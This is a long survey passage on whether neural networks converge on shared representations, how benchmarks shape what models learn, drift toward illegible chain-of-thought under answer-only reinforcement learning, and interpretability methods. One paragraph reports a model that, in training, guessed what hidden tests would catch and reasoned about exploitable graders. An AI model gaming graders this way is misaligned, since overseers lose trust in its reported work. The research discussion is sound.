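Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that larger networks seem to agree more partly because of how researchers measure agreement. They examined both the nearest-neighbour score and centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two networks by calculating the similarity of every pair of items within each network, then measuring how well the two sets of similarities match. It therefore includes pairs of items that are far apart.

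They identified two sources of false agreement. The first is a network's width, the number of values in each layer. When the width is large compared with the number of items, even random numbers get a fairly high CKA. The second is depth, because researchers don't know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 scores, and the highest will be above a typical one even if the networks have nothing in common.

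To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* at or below τ becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), so perfect agreement still scores 1. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

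Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

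Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, according to which networks converge on which items they place near each other, but not on the overall arrangement of items. They say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since networks that shared an overall arrangement would also place the same items near each other.

But their comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links the two trees shared. The calibrated overlap also increased with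 the models' ability.

To account for distance, they then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. A link twice as long in one network as in the other keeps half its weight under the most tolerant setting they highlight and almost none under the strictest. As the setting became stricter, the increase with ability flattened out for both the trees and near neighbours. On this evidence, networks are much more similar in which things they represent as related than in how far apart they place them.

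The trees may capture less global structure than they appear to. Each tree links every item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88% of the links shared between image and language models. There were usually more of the other shared links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that their number increased with model size.

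Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration that removed the trend in CKA. The threshold depends mostly on whichever layers have the highest chance score, and it can rise with model size faster than the real score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either the middle ones or the last, the correlation kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

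Their evidence has weaknesses too. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each. They predicted that calibration would weaken the trend in the Pythia family, but it did not. In another family, a different standard way of preparing the data reversed the trend on both the nearest-neighbour score and CKA. If such a small choice can turn convergence into divergence, an upward trend on one chart is poor evidence that networks are approaching a single model of reality.

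Image and language models disagree about which pairs of things are further apart, as well as about the scale of the distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by allowing one network's distances to be stretched in any way that kept their order. This explained almost none of the disagreement that remained after a simple rescaling.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A thousand pictures is a sparse sample of the world. If a collection contains only one other car, both networks will probably choose it as the nearest neighbour of a car, however differently they represent cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the test with much larger collections. In these, the two choices can both be sensible and still not match, because an image network might find another car seen from the same angle while a language model finds a caption about the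 same model of car.

For one image network and one language model, the results were as follows:

| Items to choose from | Score with *k* = 10 | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Each picture had ten nearest neighbours in each network. On average, the two networks shared more than one of these neighbours per picture in the small collection, but only about one for every twelve pictures in the large one. The overlap in the large collection is still far above chance, but networks with the same representation would share all ten neighbours whatever the collection's size.

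Having more items to choose from doesn't by itself explain the fall in scores. Koepke and colleagues tested pairs of networks that process the same kind of data. As the collection grew from about a thousand items to a million, two language models of different sizes kept a score between 0.59 and 0.62 with *k* = 1, and two related image networks stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Poor captions don't explain the fall either. When Koepke and colleagues had another model write detailed descriptions of about 500 words for a million pictures, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

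Agreement between images and language did hold up when *k* grew with the collection, so that each list contained the nearest 1% of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues infer that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration was not very local and amounted to agreement about broad categories. For example, two networks can both put a car near other cars without agreeing on which cars are most alike.

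Shi and colleagues agree that keeping *k* fixed while the collection grows makes the comparison finer, and say this explains at least part of the fall. In their own test with up to 16,384 pictures, each doubling of the collection cut the score by about a third when an image model was paired with a language model, by 14% for pairs of image networks, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. The score for an unrelated pair would halve. These differences are the most informative part of the result because the comparison became harder by the same amount for every pair.

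Koepke and colleagues also found that image networks and language models agree less on the fine structure of their representations than on the broad structure. Using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, they compared how two networks rank all pairs of items by distance. When they kept only the three main directions in which each network's representations vary, the rankings of an image network and a language model had a correlation of 0.75. With all the directions, the correlation fell to 0.55. Two networks of the same kind still agreed when all the directions were included, so the additional directions reflect structure shared within each kind rather than noise.

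The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with image networks stopped rising as the models got better at reasoning tests. It still rose somewhat as they got better at tests closer to predicting text. The image networks were kept fixed, so agreement might still grow with better ones.

They compare the two kinds of network to animals with different *Umwelten*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used this word for the world as a particular species perceives it, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. If the comparison is right, a network's fine-grained concepts depend heavily on what it can sense. A network with sensors that people lack might develop distinctions that people don't have, though it could still share their broad categories.

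Even networks that represent their inputs alike may use those representations differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, and found that their representations were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. The clock and pizza networks are a simple example, since both represent numbers as a circle but add them by different methods.

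### Comparisons with people

Colour is one of the clearest cases in which networks resemble people. People see orange as closer to red than to blue, and psychologists have mapped many such judgements. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar map from language models trained only on text. They also obtained roughly the same map from photographs alone, by counting how often colours appear near each other.

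For more complicated concepts, researchers often use an odd-one-out task. A person who sees a hammer, a saw and a cat will probably pick the cat, which implies that they find the hammer and the saw more alike. From millions of such choices, a program can infer a small set of dimensions, such as "is a tool" or "is an animal", that predicts which objects people find similar. Researchers can give a network the same task and compare its dimensions with the human ones.

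In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, including one that also accepts pictures. They found 66 dimensions in these choices, which were mostly easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do. They concluded that such models develop human-like concepts of objects.

That conclusion may go too far, because a language model learns to continue human writing. When someone asks it for the odd one out, it may answer as a person would because it has learned what people say, whatever representations it uses for other purposes. Its choices show that it has access to human concepts but don't rule out others.

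Florian Mahner and colleagues avoided this problem, also in 2025, by calculating the choices directly from the internal activity of a network that classifies photographs. This network's dimensions also looked easy to interpret at first. But when the researchers compared them directly with human dimensions, they found substantial differences. The network relied much more on visual properties, such as shape or texture, while people relied more on what the objects are. A researcher who only looked at the pictures that most strongly activated a dimension, and gave it a familiar name, could easily have missed these differences.

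The philosopher Timo Freiesleben criticised the wider belief behind such naming in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). Many researchers assume that networks must develop abstract human concepts to perform complex tasks, and some believe individual nodes store them. Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts to make their predictions, and that the evidence is against individual nodes storing human concepts.

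His point about non-human concepts is hard to dispute. A network's success shows that it has found distinctions that work for the task, and people's distinctions are only one set that might work. His point about nodes is less of an obstacle to finding human concepts, because a feature can also be a direction involving many nodes.

### A shared world or shared data

Training data is a simpler explanation than natural abstraction for why networks agree with each other and resemble people. The networks learn from text that people wrote and pictures that people took, and many learn from the same parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect this overlap to produce agreement about broad categories.

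Some agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. One likely reason is that an untrained network still turns similar inputs into similar activity, so two networks with similar designs will largely preserve the same similarities. These results show that a high score needn't mean that two networks have learned anything about the world. But we can't tell from them what share of the agreement between trained models comes from their design, since training could replace one kind of agreement with another.

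*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that words on related topics clustered reliably in three of the four models tested, but synonyms did so in only one. If language models converged on meanings, synonyms should be close together even when the words look nothing alike. Words on the same topic often occur together in text, so the result fits shared statistics of human writing better than a deeper agreement about meaning, although the paper leaves the question open.

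*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical problem that two networks can have matching patterns without either pattern standing for anything. An alignment score doesn't measure how the networks use those patterns. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

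Shared data could produce a shared, human-like concept without a natural abstraction. Contraband, for example, may include ivory, cigarettes and forged banknotes. A learner that examined only the goods would have no reason to group them, because what they have in common is that some law forbids them. But any language model will learn the concept from human writing, so the models will agree with one another and with people.

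Human-made data doesn't rule out natural abstractions either. People may have a word for dogs because dogs form a distinct group that almost any learner would notice. A network that learns "dog" from captions would then be learning a natural abstraction from human labels. But it would also agree with people if the concept were particular to humans, so more studies of networks trained on captions and web pages can't show which explanation is right.

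The colour study seems a better test, because one of its maps used no words. But people chose the photographs, and engineers design cameras to record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those ranges of light. Bees also see ultraviolet, so their view of the same meadow might produce a different map. Huh and colleagues mention a similar influence on the networks themselves, because researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and so may produce human-like representations even if others are possible.

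The double-pendulum network, which learned only from video, comes closer to avoiding human concepts. It found different variables when Chen and colleagues retrained it, but this could still count as convergence under the theory of natural latents. The theory doesn't predict that two learners will use the same numbers, only that each could calculate the other's natural latents from its own. Any two complete descriptions of the pendulum would meet that condition.

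A stronger experiment would use recordings that people neither selected nor described, preferably from sensors unlike human senses, such as recordings of the electric fields around fish. Researchers would train several networks of different designs on separate recordings and check whether each network's concepts could be calculated from the others'. If so, that would be good evidence that the agreement came from the world and not from human data. They would still have to test whether people could learn those concepts.

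## How tests built from human problem solving shape what is learned

Tests, like training data, let people influence what networks learn. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers usually try to keep its questions out of the training data so that a network can't memorise the answers. Even when gradient descent doesn't use the benchmark, people use the scores to decide what to build next.

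### How a test reaches a network that never trained on it

Tests shape what networks learn partly by influencing which designs and training data researchers choose. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most vision researchers soon switched to similar designs. Researchers also compare mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best test scores. They may stop working on a design that is better at something no popular test measures.

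Developers can also model practice tasks on a test. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, has separate training and test questions. A language model that practises on the training questions learns, without seeing the test questions, that each problem has one numerical answer and that the text contains the numbers it needs. Anyone can write thousands more practice problems in the same style.

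A network may even learn about how its work is graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In some of them, the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, rather than by considering what the task required. It more often reasoned about being graded in training tasks whose graders had exploitable flaws.

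Finally, people choose which trained networks to keep. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, saved versions during training, and kept the version of each model that did best on 128 withheld questions. This normal practice can favour a shortcut. Suppose a lab trains ten networks on the skin photographs from the invented example, and five learn to rely on the mark in the corner while the other five learn to rely on the skin. On new photographs from the same two hospitals, the networks that use the mark will be right about 90% of the time, and those that use the skin about 85%. The lab will keep a network that uses the mark, even though none of the networks trained on the new photographs.

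Picking the best of 1,024 networks by test score conveys at most as much information about the test as ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is far too little to teach a network the answers to a thousand questions, but one yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between a network that relies on marks and one that relies on skin. The choices also accumulate, because each generation of networks tends to start from the designs that scored best in the previous one.

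### What a score selects for

Most benchmarks grade only the answer, so they permit any method that produces it. The clock and pizza networks would both get a perfect score on a test of modular addition. A test written by people limits the topics to things that people can ask about and grade, but it affects which method is learned only if it includes cases where different methods give different answers. For example, photographs from a third hospital would have exposed the networks that relied on marks.

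In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. An addition test usually has construct validity for children, because a child who gets fifty sums right can almost certainly add, but a program might get them right by looking up the answers in a table. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that conclusions from psychological tests depend on many background assumptions about how people work, and that we have no reason to take these for granted with language models.

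Some tests of supposedly human abilities don't reward the answers that people give. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. Each item has one official answer, and people agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

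Even when most people agree with the official answer, testing models on it can favour those that behave less like people. Suppose 70% of people think an act is permissible and 30% don't, and the official answer is "permissible". A model that always gives that answer to such questions scores 100%, while one that varies its answers as people do scores 70%, so the lab drops the second model. Accuracy measures what Ying and colleagues call human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, but not human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about similar things.

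### More accurate and less like people

Neural networks can get better at recognising objects in images while becoming less like humans in how they do it. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet with people who had marked the parts of each photograph that helped them recognise the object. As networks became more accurate, the parts they relied on became less like the ones people relied on. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that the activity inside newer, more accurate networks was also a worse predictor of the activity of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains.

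Nobody had selected for this difference. It may arise because once a network recognises most objects by their obvious parts, it gains its last few points of accuracy from backgrounds, textures and the sort of invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. But high accuracy doesn't require this difference. Fel and colleagues also trained networks with an extra term in the loss that penalised them for relying on different parts of an image than people do, and these networks became both more accurate and more human-like.

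Later results don't all follow the early trend. When a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people nearly always call it a cat, while most older networks called it an elephant. A Google network from 2023 with 22 billion weights chose the shape in 87% of such cases, compared with about 96% for people. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported that as networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of people, but their match with recordings from primate brains levelled off. Whether networks are becoming more human-like therefore depends on what is compared.

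### A test built on what infants know

ARC-AGI is a test designed to rely on human assumptions and nothing else. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early. It includes simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and that agents have goals.

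A rule may seem obvious to people only because they have this knowledge. Infinitely many rules fit any three examples. "Move the blue shape until it touches the red one" seems natural to people because they see the squares as shapes. ARC-AGI therefore measures how quickly a system finds the rules that people would find, which is narrower than learning in general. Chollet accepted this and argued that a fair comparison between people and machines requires stating the knowledge it assumes.

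The puzzles still score answers. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave models simple puzzles of this type and asked them to state the rule as well. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their stated rules were more often surface shortcuts that happened to fit. (A stated rule isn't always the one a model used, so this evidence is indirect.)

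ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players must discover both the aim and the controls, and are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at release scored 0.5%. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it each game state and returns its moves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the record of play that the model works from.

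The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The rise from 0.5% is very large either way, but we can't tell from a score how much of it came from better learning in general and how much from practice on similar games, or whether Astra thinks about the games as people do.

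### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Millière and Rathkopf describe two opposite biases in how people interpret such scores. Anthropomorphic bias is crediting a model with a human ability because it did well on a human test. Anthropocentric bias is holding a model to human standards without good reason and dismissing abilities that work differently from human ones. They think researchers worried about the first bias have often shown the second.

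One form of anthropocentric bias is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one experiment, researchers tested whether language models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" isn't. Asking a model which sentence is better requires it to make a judgement about grammar and express it in the right format. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences requires neither, and this often gave better results. The models had some grasp of the grammar that direct questions didn't always reveal.

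Unequal test conditions can make models look less capable than people. In one comparison, people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Limits on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat part of its internal computation as often as the researchers allow. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." The model favoured "jars" when allowed few repetitions, but correctly favoured "glow sticks" when allowed more. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in their head but can with pen and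 paper.

It is harder to tell which demands are incidental. Some models that solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Sceptics concluded that these models can't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf consider a demand incidental if the part of the system that fails isn't one of the parts that explain its successes. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the system works, which is usually what people are trying to find out.

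Astra's two scores raise the same problem. If the test is meant to measure whether a system can work out the rules of a new game, keeping a tidy record of play is arguably incidental, like having paper for notes. If it is meant to measure learning over long experience, remembering what happened is part of the ability, and the second harness does some of that remembering for the system. Someone who chooses the test's purpose only after seeing the scores can defend either conclusion.

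The other form of anthropocentric bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a successful model is competent because its method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that has only memorised a table of sums isn't competent at addition, because it fails on new sums, but that a model with a general method is, however strange the method looks. By this standard, the clock network is competent at addition.

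Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. A critic might say human abilities should be the standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf's approach seems right for deciding whether a model has an ability, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do, because two general methods can still fail in different places.

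### Whether tests should reward being human-like

The best reason to test whether a system is human-like is that people can predict a human-like system more easily. Ying and colleagues argue that people can work more easily with a system that reasons and errs as they do, because they can anticipate its behaviour as they would a colleague's. Such a system would also be a better substitute for people in simulations. Where no correct answer exists, as with humour or many moral questions, a model can only be compared with the distribution of human answers. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from enough people and comparing the model with the whole distribution.

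They limit this to tests meant to measure human-likeness. In theorem proving or predicting protein shapes, copying human mistakes would make a system worse. Accepting only human methods would also exclude solutions that people could have learned from.

These tests may also fail to make networks easier to understand because, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, a system can produce human-like judgements from entirely non-human internal representations. Developers who select for human-like answers would keep such a system, and people would then expect it to behave like a person in situations no test had covered. The extra loss term that Fel and colleagues used is more promising because it influences which parts of a picture a network uses as well as its answers, though it doesn't determine what the network does with those parts.

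### Reasoning that nobody marks

The effect of rewarding only the answer can be observed more directly in language models, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains such models on rewards from a verifier, as Absolute Zero did. In the simplest version, the verifier checks the answer but not the reasoning.

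Let *x* be a question, *z* the reasoning text and *y* the correct answer. Sullivan and Koller write the model's chance of earning the reward as a sum over every text it might produce:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Each term is the chance that the model writes *z*, multiplied by the chance that it then answers correctly. Whether a person can read *z* makes no difference. If a clear text and a garbled one both lead to the right answer 90% of the time, training does not favour the clear one, and if the garbled one's rate rises to 91%, training favours it.

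Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, is different because it scores every token of the reasoning. If the next word in a solution is "so" and the model gave it a probability of one in a million, that word alone adds 13.8 to the loss.

Sullivan and Koller prove that a model's language can drift without limit under answer-only rewards, but only up to a fixed bound under supervised fine-tuning. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and suggest that labs may have to give up readable reasoning to get better models. This last step depends on how they measure drift:

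LD(π) = average over *x* of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) × ln[*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

Here *P* is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer, and the sum covers all possible pairs. Suppose people get a certain arithmetic problem wrong 10% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as people. If the model is also wrong 10% of the time, its drift is 0. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, its drift is 0.37, and if it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is 1.06. As its error rate approaches 0, its drift grows without limit, even though it still writes ordinary English.

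Sullivan and Koller accept that this kind of drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model follows the faulty reasoning of people with correct answers, the words must have changed their meaning. But a model can also write better reasoning than people usually do, in plain words. Their proof counts that as drift too, so it doesn't show that readable reasoning involves a tradeoff. They haven't yet tested the claim by experiment.

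Their experiments are more informative about whether drift happens in practice. They trained three small models on GSM8K five times with each method, for a total of 30 runs. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought short at different points and had other language models guess the final answer from the fragment without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, the guesses were less accurate when the text came from reinforcement learning. For Qwen, the training method made almost no difference.

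Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen already produced the correct answer to about 61% of the questions, but often kept writing and gave another answer, so it mostly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma could do very little at first. If the explanation is right, drift should be greatest on new and difficult tasks. But with only three models, the cause could be something else about Qwen. The measure also penalises text that states its result late, even if every sentence is clear.

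Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble reading text from copies of themselves trained the same way from different random seeds, so the copies hadn't developed a shared private language. The change could be subtle, as in one problem where the model treated the cost of a dog as the cost of grooming it.

### Fourteen models and a card puzzle

Larger models drift much further. In 2025 Arun Jose tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Ten had been trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and six Claude models, and four were ordinary language models. Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and graded each chunk on a scale where 1 meant clear text and scores above 5 meant text that was hard to follow. In one response to a chemistry question, "benzene" became "benz Sibelius".

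Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but returned to readable language for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, almost never wrote illegibly, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The text became less legible later in the chain of thought and on harder questions, even after Jose controlled for their greater length.

To test whether QwQ needed the illegible parts of its reasoning, Jose cut the reasoning off where it reached a grade of 6 and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%. But the cut also removed any useful reasoning that came later, and a model may do worse simply because it has less text to work with, which weakens the evidence that QwQ needed the illegible parts. Cutting readable reasoning at the same point would give a fairer comparison.

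Jose also had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether it did better when its reasoning was less legible. The correlation between legibility and correct answers was only 0.06, so less legible reasoning apparently did little to improve QwQ's answers.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models, which had seemed to be an exception because they were capable and still reasoned readably. The new model's reasoning was occasionally almost completely illegible, and the worst cases came from a card puzzle used in training. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in ordinary language, but in most long attempts it gradually slid into invented jargon, hyphens, arrows and skull symbols. It usually returned to ordinary language shortly before using a tool or addressing a person.

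Anthropic prints a long extract, and a reader can work out some of it. The puzzle seems to be a kind of solitaire with three spare places for cards. The model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL", which appears to list the cards in those places and how many are still free. The skulls seem to mark dead ends. This part, at least, is shorthand for things any card player understands, though following pages of it would be exhausting. In the review of training, the researchers found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

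### Compression, residue or missing pressure

A shorthand like this suggests that illegible reasoning is useful compression. A model that can track a position in ten characters has more room for planning, and training might reward it for that. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some support. It tested how much 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models helped weaker models finish the same tasks, and found that reasoning from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped least. But strong models' reasoning may also be harder to follow because they skip steps they don't need, as experts do, without using a code.

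Compression doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it should make illegible attempts succeed more often than legible ones at the same question, and Jose found almost no such difference. Efforts to produce compression deliberately have also failed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments on small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers rewarded one model for reasoning in about 50 tokens, it mostly stopped doing useful work and adjusted its text to hit 50 tokens exactly, rather than inventing a shorthand.

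Other results in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* fit the explanation that the odd text is a harmless by-product. Models trained at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, produced scraps of code and foreign scripts in the middle of their reasoning, but they still wrote the steps needed for the answer in plain English. A model rewarded for differing from its original version often solved the problem normally and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks.

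Reinforcement learning could easily produce such residue. When an attempt succeeds, training makes the whole text more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. The large models are harder to explain this way because their text becomes less legible on harder questions and can, as in the card puzzle, reflect what is happening in the problem. These small models were also solving mostly easy problems under artificial pressures. A model that keeps producing residue might eventually learn to use it.

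The best-supported explanation is that training puts no pressure on the model to be readable, and this is compatible with both of the other explanations. It explains why nothing stops the drift, whether or not the resulting text is useful. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)*, a weaker model with fixed weights can take over at any word from the stronger model being trained and continue its reasoning. If the weaker model can't follow the text, the reward falls. The stronger model's language stayed closer to the weaker one's than it did under ordinary training, so pressure to be readable does affect how a model writes.

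It is still unclear how much adding such a pressure reduces accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, which mixed English and Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made it more readable but less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)*, however, cites a small model in which a similar reward restored consistent language with no loss of accuracy. Both rewards concern which language a model uses, so neither ensures that the text makes sense.

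Grading reasoning on how it reads could also teach a model to write pleasant explanations that have little to do with how it gets its answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning (2026)* tests whether the reasoning text affects the model's answer and whether another reader could reach the same answer from it. Rewarding correct answers alone didn't ensure either. Both improved during reinforcement learning when supervised training came first. The researchers also tried rewarding them directly.

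Researchers could better test what illegible text does by replacing each strange passage with a plain one that seems to contain the same steps, then having the model continue from there. If the model did just as well, the passage was probably shorthand for something people can say. If it did worse, the rewriting might have missed something, or the model might work better with the style it learned in training. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests distinguishing these two explanations by training new models on the same reasoning with and without the strange parts, so that each model is used to the text it works with.

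## Translating machine concepts into human terms

A reader can guess at parts of even a garbled chain of thought because it is made of words and symbols, but the activity inside a network consists only of numbers, and researchers need special methods to put it into words. These methods work well for checking whether a network represents a concept that researchers already have in mind. They are much less reliable at finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

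### Finding what one looks for

A probe is a small program that learns to detect one property from a network's activity. To build a probe for sarcasm, researchers label remarks as sarcastic or sincere, record the activity each remark produces, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They can't build a probe for a property they haven't thought of, because they would have no labels. Pierucci and colleagues point out that many other methods also start from human categories. Network Dissection, for example, compares each node with a fixed list of visual concepts such as textures and colours.

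Searching a network only for human concepts creates a bias. If researchers look for 100 such concepts and find 90, they can't tell from that result whether the network has ten other concepts or ten million.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero and found many strong correspondences, although the program was trained without human games. This is good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human examples, but it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge those concepts cover.

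A failed search for human concepts is also hard to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be true, but the deeper layers might instead store the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect. Or the network might have already used a concept and kept only the result, as someone who has added up a bill may forget the individual prices.

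### Features without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of candidate features. It takes in the activity *x*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and gives each of many thousands of features a strength *f*, which is nearly always 0. Each feature also has a direction *d*. To rebuild the activity, the autoencoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

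*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + ...

In a common version, training reduces this loss:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + ...)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activity. The second term penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the activity with that feature alone at a strength of 5, which lowers the penalty because the total strength falls from 7 to 5. If the first two directions stood for "chemistry" and "danger", the third might stand for "poison".

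Human judgement enters after training, when researchers, or a language model they use, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it. They then check whether the name predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Because researchers judge autoencoders partly by how many features pass this test, they tend to treat a feature that nobody can name as a fault in the autoencoder, when it could represent a concept that people lack. Successful names therefore can't show that most of a network's features are nameable. The names also don't cover the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, since that part doesn't belong to any feature.

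The features also depend on the autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of a language model with the same data, changing only the random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. The other features aren't necessarily spurious, since one autoencoder may use a single "poison" feature where another uses "chemistry" and "danger" together. But if a network's activity can be divided into features in many ways, the share of features that people can name in one autoencoder isn't the share of the network's concepts that they can name.

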